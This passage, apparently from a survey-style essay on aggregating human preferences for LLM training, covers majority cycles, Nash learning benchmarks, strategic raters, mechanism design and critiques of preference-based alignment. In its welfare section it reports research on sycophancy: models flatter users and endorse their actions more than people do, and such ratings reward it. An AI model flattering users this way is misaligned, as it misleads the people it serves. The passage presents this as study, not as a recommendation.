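Existing data may also understate disagreement, because the answers people compare are too similar. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and picked one of four answers to each. Two answers expressed opposite values, such as religious tradition and secular reason; the third was balanced; and the fourth was a default reply from Llama 3.3 70B. Most people's average choices fell near the middle, but in every country a substantial share leaned towards each combination of values.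 The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 leading models of the time. In English, nearly all the replies leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of the human scores. When a model wrote four replies to one prompt, on average only 15% of the sets included a reply with traditional values.

This affects even PRISM, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues call the most diverse open preference data set before their own. PRISM has demographically balanced annotators, conversations about values and replies from 21 models. Yet none of the four common methods they tried, including DPO, reliably learned from it to favour any of the values in the survey. Results improved greatly when they asked one model to write four replies with diverse values at once, which raised the share of sets with a traditional reply to 60%. They used this technique to collect Community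 Alignment, a data set of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries.

Nash learning is less sensitive than the standard method to how often each answer appears in the comparison pool, but it cannot learn what people think of a kind of answer that hardly appears there. If a developer is worried about neglected users, improving the candidate answers may help more than improving the training objective.

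### Why disagreement need not produce cycles

MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have only two answers per prompt, and a cycle needs at least three, so neither dataset can show whether preferences are cyclic. The causes of disagreement still give a clue about whether cycles occur. Suppose each person has an ideal length and likes an answer less the further it is from that length. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority preferences can't form a cycle when everyone's preferences have this shape, which he called single-peaked.

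The original ankle example fits this pattern. Its three groups wanted a short, a medium and a long answer, and nobody ranked the medium answer last. The later version produced a cycle only because 30% of users ranked the two-page survey first, the one-line verdict second and the verdict with reasons last. Some runners might prefer both the longest and the shortest answer to the one in between, but it would be odd if nearly a third did. Cycles are more plausible when people care about several qualities, for example if some judge by length, others by tone and others by how cautious the advice is.

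An earlier result puts a rough upper limit on how common cycles are in one set of real votes. In the Habermas Machine elections, each over four statements, the linear reward that Nasipuri and colleagues fitted with their own method reversed at most 1.72% of the majority preferences. Any reward must reverse at least one majority preference in an election that contains a cycle. Each election has six pairs of statements, so at most about 10% of the elections contained a cycle, and the true figure could be much lower. However, the statements came from a system built to find common ground, so other material might produce more cycles.

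Published rates of majority cycles in people's judgements of assistants' answers are hard to find, so much of the case for cycles depends on theory.

### How likely cycles are in theory

The most detailed estimate comes from Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. They first prove that, if there are no ties, a reward function can agree with the majority on every pair if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Checking for cycles of three is enough. Suppose majorities prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, $y_2$ to $y_3$, $y_3$ to $y_4$, and $y_4$ to $y_1$. If a majority also prefers $y_3$ to $y_1$, then $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ form a cycle. If a majority instead prefers $y_1$ to $y_3$, then $y_1$, $y_3$ and $y_4$ form a cycle. Repeating this argument reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three.

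Three answers can be ranked in six ways. Liu and colleagues drew the share of people holding each ranking at random, with every mix equally likely, and about 6% of the mixes were cyclic.

Cycles become much more likely as the number of answers grows. Suppose three annotators each rank the answers at random. For any three answers, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, or one in 18. A list of 100 answers can be divided into 33 separate triples, whose random rankings are independent. The chance that none of these triples is cyclic is therefore $(17/18)^{33}$, or about 15%. With 300 answers it is 0.3%. Liu and colleagues prove that, for any panel of at least three annotators, the chance of avoiding every cycle shrinks exponentially with the number of answers. A language model can write far more than 300 answers to a prompt, so they conclude that a reward will almost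 surely fail to capture human preferences.

Real annotators don't rank at random, so Liu and colleagues extend the result to the Luce model. Each answer $y_i$ has a positive weight $\lambda_i$, and a person builds a ranking from the top down, choosing each next answer from those remaining with probability proportional to its weight. If the weights stay within fixed limits, a panel of any fixed size still produces a cycle almost surely once the list of answers is long enough.

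This extension supports a narrower conclusion than it first appears to. In the Luce model, the chance that a random person ranks $y_i$ above $y_j$ is

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j} = \sigma(\log\lambda_i - \log\lambda_j)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, with $\log\lambda_i$ as the score. A single reward therefore describes every win rate exactly in the population the annotators come from, and that population's majority preferences contain no cycles. Cycles appear only in the majority votes of a small panel, where many close votes go against the population's majority by chance. If the list of answers stays the same and the weights differ, adding annotators makes the cycles disappear. The theorem is a good reason to distrust majority labels from three people, but it doesn't show that a large population has cyclic preferences.

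A cycle among some of the answers may not affect the equilibrium. Liu and colleagues give an example with four answers. Three form a cycle, but the fourth beats each of them with between 51% and 53% of the vote, so the equilibrium is always to give the fourth. They prove that, without ties, the equilibrium mixes answers exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. When three annotators rank answers at random, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of answers $n$ grows. For large panels, the rate is close to $1/n$. Liu and colleagues see this as good for minorities, because a mixture leaves room for answers that most people wouldn't choose. The mixture also depends on how closely matched the answers are.

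The argument for Nash learning would hold even if cycles were rare, because the standard fit can override a majority even when there is no cycle, as it did in the original ankle example.

### Judges that contradict themselves

Munos and colleagues trace research on whether individual people have cyclic preferences back to the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1969 work, but they don't take a side. For training, the more practical question is often whether language models are consistent, because they now make so many of the comparisons.

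Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested two older judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. For each of four sets of three models, they had the judge compare the models' replies to the same instructions, two at a time. The judge saw each pair twice in each order, and they averaged the results. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were cyclic on 4% of the instructions when the models differed clearly in ability and on 8% when they were closely matched. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the rate was 21% to 23% in every set. A judge choosing at random between each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was barely more consistent than chance. Much of the inconsistency came from the order in which the judge saw the answers.

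These cycles largely disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over the whole set of instructions. The overall win rates among 20 models, as judged by GPT-4-Turbo, contained no cycles, though a few appeared when the researchers made only one call per comparison and put the answers in a random order. To rank the models, they recommended comparing every model with every other and fitting a Bradley–Terry score to the results. This raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote, from 95.0% to 96.4%.

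Averages over instructions matter less for Nash learning, which plays a separate game for each prompt. But a cycle is only worth preserving if it reflects people's actual interests. If a careless judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A among three nearly equal answers, mixing them is harmless but protects nobody's interests. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), which looks for cycles in models' judgements on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, treats them as contradictions. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), on deciding who should get social services first, likewise treats consistency as a basic requirement for trusting a judge.

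*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers a more charitable explanation. A model may have several consistent orderings and use a different one each time, so its pooled choices can form a cycle, just as majority votes can when each voter's ranking is consistent. A developer could then recover the separate orderings instead of discarding the cycle as noise. This is more like estimating a reward for each group than training towards one equilibrium, which uses only the pooled win rates.

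### Direct tests against reward-based training

Munos and colleagues tested Nash learning on one task, summarising Reddit posts from the TL;DR data set. They trained several versions of their method and an RLHF baseline, then had PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, compare the summaries in pairs. They considered the results promising, but this was a first demonstration on short texts with a model as the judge.

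Later tests use tasks closer to what assistants do. Wu and colleagues compared their multiplayer method, MNPO, with SPPO, INPO and DPO on a nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They used two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, in which a judge model compares replies with those of a fixed opponent. The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for length because judge models tend to favour long answers.

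In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2026) ran two tests of the game in which a leader answers first and a follower then tries to improve the answer. In the smaller test, they also trained one model with Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues' main algorithm, and another with RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method that represented RLHF. In the larger test, they started from Tulu 3, an open version of Llama 3.1 8B that had so far learned only from example answers, and compared the result with the DPO version released by Tulu's developers.

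| Method | Starting model and source of preferences | Test and judge | Method | Baseline | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Gemma 2 9B, as a baseline in the MNPO study | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-5-mini | 55.97% | DPO, 54.35% | +1.6 |
| SPPO | Same | Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini | 43.89% | DPO, 45.63% | −1.7 |
| INPO | Same | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-5-mini | 56.09% | DPO, 54.35% | +1.7 |
| INPO | Same | Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini | 48.03% | DPO, 45.63% | +2.4 |
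| MNPO | Gemma 2 9B, a reward model | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-5-mini | 57.27% | DPO, 54.35% | +2.9 |
| MNPO | Same | Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini | 52.26% | DPO, 45.63% | +6.6 |
| Nash-MD | Qwen2.5 0.5B, a preference model fitted to HelpSteer2 | Head to head, same preference model | 60.7% | RLOO, 39.3% | +21.4 |
| Stackelberg leader | Same | Same | 61.3% | RLOO, 38.7% | +22.6 |
| Stackelberg follower | Same | Same | 65.6% | RLOO, 34.4% | +31.2 |
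| Stackelberg leader | Tulu 3 8B, a 70B judge model | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 | 35.04% | DPO, 33.37% | +1.7 |
| Stackelberg follower | Same | Same | 44.57% | DPO, 33.37% | +11.2 |

The equilibrium and Stackelberg methods lead in every row but one, though several of the leads are small. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts and Arena-Hard has 500, so each score has a standard error of roughly two points, which makes SPPO's and INPO's leads over DPO hard to distinguish from chance. MNPO's lead on Arena-Hard is more convincing.

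Some of the other evidence for MNPO is weaker than it sounds. MNPO was the only method tested that scored above zero on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign of superior reasoning. It solved one of the 30 problems. On a set of knowledge and common-sense tests, it averaged 71.08%, compared with 70.68% for DPO. That entire lead comes from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, where MNPO answered eight more of the 198 questions correctly.

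### Where the gains might come from

MNPO learned from a single reward model, so its advantage can't come from handling cycles. Wu and colleagues also show that DPO, SPPO, INPO and their own method can be written as versions of one loss. The versions differ in which earlier policies the current one is compared with, how errors are penalised, and the target gap between the better and the worse answer. A test that changes all of these at once can show that one method works better than another, but not that the equilibrium caused the gain.

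Fresh data is another possible explanation. MNPO trained in three rounds, each with new prompts and new answers from the latest version of the model. DPO in its original form trains on a fixed set of comparisons, and the main text of the MNPO paper doesn't say whether the DPO baseline received the same three rounds. DPO also raised the starting model's Arena-Hard score by only 0.7 points, from 44.97% to 45.63%, which made it an easy baseline to beat. A well-tuned version with fresh answers might have done better.

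The small experiment by Pásztor and colleagues comes closer to a fair comparison. All three methods trained online from the same half-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps with batches of 32, but they weren't tuned equally. The researchers tried three learning rates and three penalty weights for every method, plus an extra setting with five values for Nash-MD and three for Stackelberg learning. If they tried every combination, they tested 45 configurations of Nash-MD and nine of RLOO.

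A bigger problem is that the preference model that judged this comparison is the one Nash-MD and Stackelberg learning had trained against. A win for Nash-MD on this measure therefore shows that the optimisation worked. The comparison used no human judges, so people might still prefer RLOO's answers.

The follower's lead also reflects an extra answer at test time, since it revises what the leader has written. Pásztor and colleagues tested whether a second attempt would help any model, and found that it mostly didn't. When RLOO revised its own answers, the preference model favoured the new version only 40% of the time. The Stackelberg follower's revisions won 61% of the time against its own leader's answers and 67% against RLOO's. This shows that training a model to improve an existing answer taught it something the other methods didn't. The result may have little to do with cycles, since a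 follower could learn to improve answers just as well if everyone agreed on what counts as an improvement.

In the larger experiment, the ranking depends on whether the results are adjusted for length. With the adjustment, the Stackelberg leader was slightly ahead of DPO. Without it, DPO won 40% of comparisons with the fixed opponent and the leader won 26%. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit instructions with checkable requirements, DPO scored 75%, the leader 72% and the follower 62%. The training data also differed, since the DPO model had learned from the answers and judgements of much stronger models. An off-the-shelf Gemma 2 9B that was not part of the experiment scored 48% on the adjusted measure, higher than all of them.

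### What a win rate against one opponent can show

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are also awkward tests of Nash learning because each compares every model with one fixed opponent. An answer's chance of beating that opponent is an ordinary reward, and the best way to win is to maximise it. Nash learning instead trains a policy to avoid losing to *any* opponent.

In the cyclic version of the ankle example, changing the benchmark's fixed opponent can reverse which method looks better. A policy trained hard on the standard reward always gives B, while the equilibrium policy mixes all three answers. The reward-trained policy wins 70% of the time against an opponent that always gives C, but only 40% of the time against one that always gives A. The equilibrium policy wins 50% of the time against either opponent. Xu and colleagues found the same weakness in practice when replacing AlpacaEval's usual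 opponent changed its ranking of real models.

A tournament between all the trained models, like the one Pásztor and colleagues ran, matches the theory better. It would be even more informative if the judges were humans who took no part in the training.

Even that would not show how the wins are distributed. Every user might prefer a policy that wins 60% of comparisons slightly more often than its rival, or 60% of users might always prefer it and the rest never. This concern motivates the risk-averse version of Nash learning. Horwitz and colleagues report that this version improved safety results in categories of harm absent from the training data, with no statistically significant loss in overall win rate.

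Wu and colleagues claim better results when annotators differ, based on a version of MNPO in which three players each learn from a different reward model. The three resulting policies scored between 56% and 60% on AlpacaEval 2 and between 50% and 51% on Arena-Hard, similar to ordinary MNPO. But all three reward models score general quality and don't represent groups of users with conflicting wishes. A benchmark with one judge also couldn't show whether such groups were better served.

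All of these experiments used research models with at most nine billion parameters, so they are also a poor guide to what large laboratories do. Munos and most of his co-authors worked at Google DeepMind when they developed Nash learning, which shows that a leading laboratory took the idea seriously, but not that it trains its assistants this way. The one detailed industrial recipe described earlier, Amazon's Rufus-Air, ends with RLHF.

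## What happens when the people who give feedback act strategically

All the methods described so far assume that people report their judgements sincerely. That is reasonable if raters don't know how the developer will use their answers, or don't care. But a person or group who knows the rule for combining judgements can sometimes get an assistant they like better by misreporting their own.

Suppose the developer asks runners with twisted ankles to score answers from 0 to 1, and trains the model to give the answer with the highest average score. The 55% of runners who prefer the one-line verdict (A) value it at 0.7 and the verdict with reasons (B) at 0.5. The other 45% value A at 0.2 and B at 0.6.

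| Reports | Average for A | Average for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 0.475 | 0.545 | B |
| The 55% report 1 for A and 0 for B | 0.64 | 0.27 | A |
| The 45% also exaggerate, with 0 for A and 1 for B | 0.55 | 0.45 | A |

When the larger group exaggerates, each of its members gains 0.2 and everyone else loses 0.4. The same lie works under Nash welfare and maximin. The scores were meant to measure how strongly people prefer an answer, but if both groups exaggerate, they show only which answer each person prefers, and the average turns into a majority vote.

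People can also manipulate plain comparisons. In the original ankle example, the standard fit ranks B first when the three answers are equally common in the pool. The users who like A best can change this by claiming to prefer the two-page survey (C) to B. If they all do this, B's Borda score falls from 0.63 to 0.45 and A wins with 0.53. Changing the winner this way takes more than 30% of all users, so one runner acting alone could not do it.

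Nash learning can also be manipulated. In the cyclic version of the example, the equilibrium gives A four times in seven, B once and C twice. The 25% of users who rank the answers B, C, A could pretend to like C best. C would then beat both A and B with 55%, and the model would always give C. These users would lose their small chance of getting B, but they would never get A, their least favourite. If B is worth 1 to them and A is worth 0, they gain whenever C is worth more than 0.2.

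### Rules that make honesty the best policy

A rule is *strategy-proof* if nobody can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. In the scoring example, using the median instead of the average makes the rule strategy-proof. Since the first group makes up more than half the users, the median scores are its own, 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B. A wins, so the first group has no reason to lie, and the second can't change either median. But the average utility is now 0.475, the same as when the first group lied.

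Medians of scores can still reward lying when opinions are more varied. They reliably remove the incentive to lie when people choose a point on one scale and each wants the result as close as possible to their own ideal. Suppose five users want replies of 50, 80, 100, 200 and 400 words. The average is 166, and the user who wants 400 can raise it to 286 by asking for 1,000. The median is 100, and that user can't raise it with any request.

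The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows why strategy-proof voting rules are rare. If at least three answers can win and people may rank them in any order, a strategy-proof rule that always picks a single winner must choose the same voter's favourite every time.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this to preference training. In their model, each of $k$ labelers judges $n$ pairs of answers, and a labeler's utility is a weighted sum of the answers' features. To influence the final policy, a strategic labeler answers as if they had different weights. The developer wants to maximise the labelers' average utility.

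They show that two of the welfare methods described earlier, MaxMin-RLHF and the pessimistic method of Zhong and colleagues, are not strategy-proof. Their example for the pessimistic method has two labelers, one who cares only about the first of two features and one who cares only about the second. One answer scores ½ on both features, for a total utility of 1. Another scores ¾ on the first and 0 on the second, for a total of ¾. The developer should choose the balanced answer, but the first labeler can pretend to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first. The balanced answer's apparent total then drops to ½, so the method chooses the other answer and the first labeler's utility rises from ½ to ¾. The lie doesn't hurt the first labeler because they don't care about the second feature. In the worst case, a single labeler can destroy almost all of the achievable welfare with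 a similar lie about a feature that nobody cares about.

Guaranteeing honest feedback can also greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, without further assumptions, any strategy-proof method with $k$ labelers achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare in the worst case, or 2.5% for 40 labelers. In that worst case, a single labeler always gets their way and everyone else wants something different, so ordinary losses could be far smaller.

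Their own method accepts a small incentive to lie in exchange for better welfare. It has three steps:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median weight across labelers, and do this for every set of weights within the margins of error.
3. Choose the policy that scores best under the least favourable of these medians.

The method assumes that the developer can adjust the average amount of each feature independently. If the estimates are precise, something close to a majority vote then decides each feature, and labelers can only hurt themselves by voting against their own wishes on a feature.

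With $d$ features, a labeler can gain at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$ by lying, so the temptation fades as each labeler judges more pairs. How quickly it fades depends on how well those pairs cover everything the model might do, including the policies that a lie could bring about. The loss of welfare is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

leaving out logarithms and a factor for how well the data cover the best policy. The $k$ in the second term is awkward. If the developer doubles the number of labelers, each of them has to judge four times as many pairs to keep that term the same. The paper proves these bounds but its main text reports no experiment.

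The first term also relies on the median weight being close to the average weight. Suppose an assistant can add jokes, references and safety warnings, and the developer can set each feature anywhere from −1 (never) to 1 (always). Each of three users gives a different feature a weight of 3 and the other two a weight of −1. The median weight is −1 for every feature, so the assistant never includes any of them and each user's utility is −1. If it always included all three, each user's utility would be 1. The rule makes it safe for users to report honestly, but it picks a policy that every user likes less than the opposite policy. More users of the same three types wouldn't help.

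Wojtowicz and colleagues followed up in 2026 with a wider family of strategy-proof rules, which use a separate vote for each prompt to choose between two given answers. In one version, the model answers as a randomly chosen person would. A single model that picks each answer with suitable probabilities can give everybody practically the same expected utility as a separate model for each person would.

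In the worst case, the random version can still lose almost all the achievable welfare, because a large majority with weak preferences can outvote a few people with much at stake. The loss was limited when Wojtowicz and colleagues tested it on four data sets of real choices, including the judgements of 2,387 people from Community Alignment. However, some of those people would have been better off if the assistant had chosen its answers by coin toss. This was also true under the standard method and under utilitarian welfare.

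They also find that the standard method becomes strategy-proof under certain conditions. This differs from the ankle example because the model uses its scores differently. In their analysis, the model chooses between two given answers with the probabilities that the fit predicts, so someone who lies about B and C makes it favour C over B, against their own preference. In the ankle example, training looks for one winning answer, so the same lie lowers B's chances and has no downside for the liar. A developer who optimises less aggressively may therefore give people less reason to lie. The full result requires labelers who never make random mistakes and the same mix of prompts in training and use.

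### Charging for influence

Payments can make honesty worthwhile without giving up average utility. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism does this by charging each party for the loss its presence causes the others.

In the scoring example, for every 100 users, choosing B over A raises the 45% group's total utility by 18 and lowers the 55% group's by 11. If everyone is honest, the model gives B. Without the 45% group it would have given A, so that group pays the 11 that the others lose and is still 7 better off. The 55% group pays nothing. If the 55% group exaggerates to get A, it pays 18 for something worth only 11 to it.

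*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this to a company that trains one model for several paying groups, such as departments of a firm or hospitals in the same city. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The company trains the model that maximises the sum of the groups' rewards, weighted by group size, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model.

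Without payments, a group can nearly always gain by lying about its preferences. Rewards can't be negative, and Sun and colleagues rescale each group's rewards to have the same total or the same maximum. If a group gives every answer some value but likes some more than others, it can gain by understating the value of its least favourite, whatever the other groups report. The model then gives that answer less often and the group's favourites more often.

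Let $W_{-i}(\pi)$ be the other groups' total reward under policy $\pi$, minus the penalty, and let $\pi^*$ be the policy that the company actually trains. Group $i$ pays

$$p_i = \max_{\pi} W_{-i}(\pi) - W_{-i}(\pi^*)$$

Each group $i$ pays an amount equal to how much better the others could have done without it. Sun and colleagues prove that no group can then gain by lying about its rewards or its size, and that an honest group never pays more than the model is worth to it. With a KL penalty, any other payments that guarantee honesty can differ from these only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. If errors in training distort each reward by at most $\epsilon$, a group with $w$ members can gain at most $2w\epsilon$ by lying about its rewards.

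The main drawback is the money and computing required, because the company needs an extra training run for each group to calculate what would have happened without that group. Sun and colleagues suggest two approximations that need less computing. Using versions of the model saved during the main run adds almost no computing, but it no longer guarantees honesty. Stopping the extra runs early preserves the guarantee, but the company may have to pay a group. The payments also require an objective that adds up the groups' rewards, so they don't work for Nash welfare or MaxMin-RLHF.

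Sun and colleagues tested the payments on Llama 2 7B with two simulated groups at a time. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other funny ones. In another, the groups cared about the quality and faithfulness of summaries. A group could get a model it liked better by overstating its size or exaggerating how much its tastes differed from the other group's, but the payments made both lies unprofitable. To save computation, the researchers chose from a fixed set of blended models instead of training a new one for each report.

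Testing two kinds of lie is enough to illustrate a theorem, but it would be a weak test of an approximation that the theorem's guarantee no longer covers. An and Du describe this problem in auctions designed by neural networks, where a search for profitable lies can miss the most profitable ones and so understate how much bidders can gain by lying.

Payments suit a small group of organisations that share a model and already have contracts with its supplier. Each organisation must be able to submit a complete reward model, although *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) studies a version for allocating resources in which participants give only preference feedback. Charging millions of users for the influence of their ratings seems impractical, and it would favour people who can afford to pay.

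### When each model trains the next

The company that runs an assistant doesn't need to lie in its ratings, because it controls the training and, with GTAlign, can edit the payoffs directly. Its influence can also build up if each model learns from selected answers of the previous one.

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Game*, model this as a loop with two players, the model's owner and its public. The owner selects outputs that it likes, and the next model learns from them. The public then likes or shares some of the new model's outputs, and these join the data for the next round. Both sides select by a Bradley–Terry rule, so they pick outputs with higher rewards more often. The loop has three possible long-run outcomes:

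- If the owner and the public have the same favourites, only those favourites survive. If there is just one, the model eventually produces nothing else.
- If their favourites partly overlap, only the shared ones survive.
- If they have no favourites in common, only the owner's survive, and among these the ones the public likes best.

Falahati and colleagues prove that neither side can gain by misreporting its preferences. Much as in the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, this is because one side always gets its way, so the result is less reassuring than it sounds. In all three cases the owner ends up with one of its favourites, and the public gets whatever it likes best among them.

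When preferences are opposed, the outcome depends on how much the public's selections count. The analysis assumes that each new model reproduces the owner's selection exactly. If both selections fed fully into the next round, and both sides chose from large pools, each round would multiply an output's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r_O+r_P}$, where $r_O$ and $r_P$ are the owner's and the public's rewards. The output with the highest *sum* of rewards would then survive. Suppose X is worth 1 to the owner and 0 to the public, Z is the reverse, and Y is worth 0.8 to both. Under the theorem X survives, but with equal influence Y would. Exaggeration would also become useful again, since an owner who selected as if its rewards were five times as large would get X.

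The paper's impossibility theorem says that when the two sides' favourites differ, the loop can't have all three of these properties:

- Some outputs that only the owner likes best survive, and so do some that only the public likes best.
- Swapping the two sides' preferences leaves the result unchanged.
- The result doesn't depend on what the first model produced.

Falahati and colleagues conclude that designers must choose which property to sacrifice. But their other theorems imply that the first property always fails in this loop because outputs that only the public likes best disappear, so giving up equal influence wouldn't bring them back. A designer who wants variety would need a different selection rule or a steady supply of fresh data from people, since the analysis assumes that selected machine-written data eventually swamp the original data.

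The experiments use simulated owners and publics. In one, GPT-2 learned to write very short texts while each side selected for its preferred length. When the two sides wanted different lengths, the texts settled at around four words. Falahati and colleagues count this as a win for the owner, but they give the owner's preferred range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, and only the second range includes four.

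### Who has a reason to lie

Paid raters have some power to skew the model but little motive. OpenAI had about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, so each supplied 2.5% of the judgements on average, but few such raters are likely to care enough about the finished model to answer strategically. Careless or unstable answers are probably a bigger problem, and a rule that rewards honesty can't help much if people have no settled preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that leaving out the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

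Users have more reason to care, and there is good evidence that they change their behaviour when they expect to benefit. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 750 people listened to songs on a music player. Participants who were told that the system learned mainly from "like" and "dislike" buttons used them 1.9 times as often as those told that it learned mainly from listening time. Behaviour also differed between people who expected personal recommendations afterwards and people who didn't. Nearly half of the participants said that they changed their behaviour on real platforms to influence their recommendations, and some ignored songs they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones.

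People also act strategically outside the laboratory. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) cites studies of TikTok users who changed how they scrolled after learning that their scrolling shaped their feed, and of Uber drivers who changed which rides they accepted when the company's algorithm changed. These people were mostly trying to improve their own results. Someone who rates a shared assistant has much less to gain, because one rating among millions hardly changes the model.

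Groups can overcome this by acting together. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes research on TikTok users who followed and shared certain accounts partly to change what other people saw, because they believed the platform was suppressing marginalised identities. The same tactic could work on an assistant that learns from its users' ratings. Changing the outcome in the ankle example took 30% of all users, but if only a few dozen people rate answers on a political or commercial topic, a small campaign or a company promoting a product could supply most of the ratings.

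Developers who collect ratings from the public can try to filter them. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes using known differences in quality between models to decide how much weight to give each user's judgements. That should catch people who click at random, but it could miss a campaigner who rates honestly on everything except one topic.

Strategy-proof rules only prevent people from gaining by lying alone, so groups may still gain by lying together. Under the median rule, none of the three users who each want one feature and mildly dislike the other two can gain alone. But if the user who wants jokes and the user who wants references agree to ask for both, the assistant will always include both. Each of their utilities rises from −1 to 3, while that of the user who wants safety warnings falls from −1 to −5.

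## Whether satisfied preferences amount to welfare, and whose count

An assistant can serve people badly even if every rater reports honestly and the developer learns exactly what each one prefers. Raters may prefer answers that do them no good, one person's utilities may not be comparable with another's, and the people affected by the answers may not be those who rated them. Methods that maximise welfare assume that none of these problems arises. The standard method and Nash learning do not need a common scale of utility, but they still rely on raters to know what is good for people and to represent everyone affected.

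### Liking an answer and benefiting from it

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes several things an assistant might follow, including a person's instructions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences and interests. Revealed preferences are those people's choices show, and ideal preferences are those they would have if rational and well informed. The runner with the twisted ankle may ask for a plain yes or no and hope for a yes, but would probably want to be told to rest if they knew that a ligament was torn. A comparison between two answers records only the revealed preference.

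Flattery shows how much this can matter. Suppose one reply compliments the runner's commitment and says yes, while another advises seeing a doctor before racing. If 60% of raters prefer the first, standard preference optimisation with a weak KL penalty can produce a model that flatters the runner nearly every time, and Nash learning without a penalty produces one that always does. If every group of users enjoys flattery, maximin and Nash welfare favour it too. Changing how the method combines preferences can't correct a mistake that everyone's preferences share.

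In 2025, Myra Cheng and co-authors found that the 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants in total, flattering replies about a personal conflict left people more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated those replies as better and were more willing to use the model again. Some participants may have been right about the conflict, so the experiments don't prove that flattery left everyone worse off, but training a model on their ratings would have rewarded flattery whether or not it harmed them.

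### The case against preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that the problem is more fundamental than poorly informed raters. A preference only ranks two options. People construct it from reasons and values such as honesty or health, and those reasons determine what they will want next time. One runner may pick the one-line verdict because she has had the same injury before, and another because he is reading on a phone. Their comparisons look the same, but if the next injury is unfamiliar, she may want a full explanation and he won't.

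Some options are also hard to compare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks severe poverty and a country that offers material security without political freedom. Someone might not prefer either country, yet not regard them as equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary in one would settle the choice, but often it doesn't. When the person has to choose anyway, a utility function represents their hesitation as the two options being worth nearly the same.

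Preferences also change over time, and an assistant can help change them. A system that aims to satisfy preferences over a long period might nudge people towards wanting things that are easy to provide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences alone can't determine whether the old or new ones should count.

They want assistants to follow norms suited to their role. In their sketch, a good assistant admits that it may not know what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person decide without pretending to know which option is best. It respects the values behind a request, lets those values develop without manipulating them, and considers other people. Flattering the runner would break these norms even if the runner enjoyed it.

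Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that much of today's training already works this way, whatever developers call it. Developers usually ask raters which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which would make the raters' own lives go better. This is awkward for the welfare methods. If a reward fitted to one group's ratings measures what that group *believes* is harmless, averaging it with another group's reward is more like averaging the testimony of witnesses than balancing gains against losses, so it makes sense to give more weight to the witnesses who know more.

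### What a defender can reply

A defender of preference-based training can accept most of this and still keep the method. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves agree that preferences are useful evidence about values, and that optimising a reward is reasonable for limited tasks such as planning a trip or solving mathematics homework. Flattery may then be a reason to collect better comparisons. A developer could ask the runner for a rating a week after the race, or tell raters what a doctor found. Many people who enjoyed being told they were right might object if they knew it was harming their friendships.

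Someone also has to choose the norms. In Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, a model judges answers by a written list of principles called a constitution. Halpern and colleagues observe in their survey of social choice that such a list itself combines people's preferences, this time over principles. Someone must then apply the list, and Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, points to findings that the principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial part of preference data. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examines two data sets about harmful and helpful answers and argues that annotators have too much unexamined freedom to decide which principle matters more. So a developer who switches to norms still has to settle disagreements, and could override people's wishes because of principles those people never accepted.

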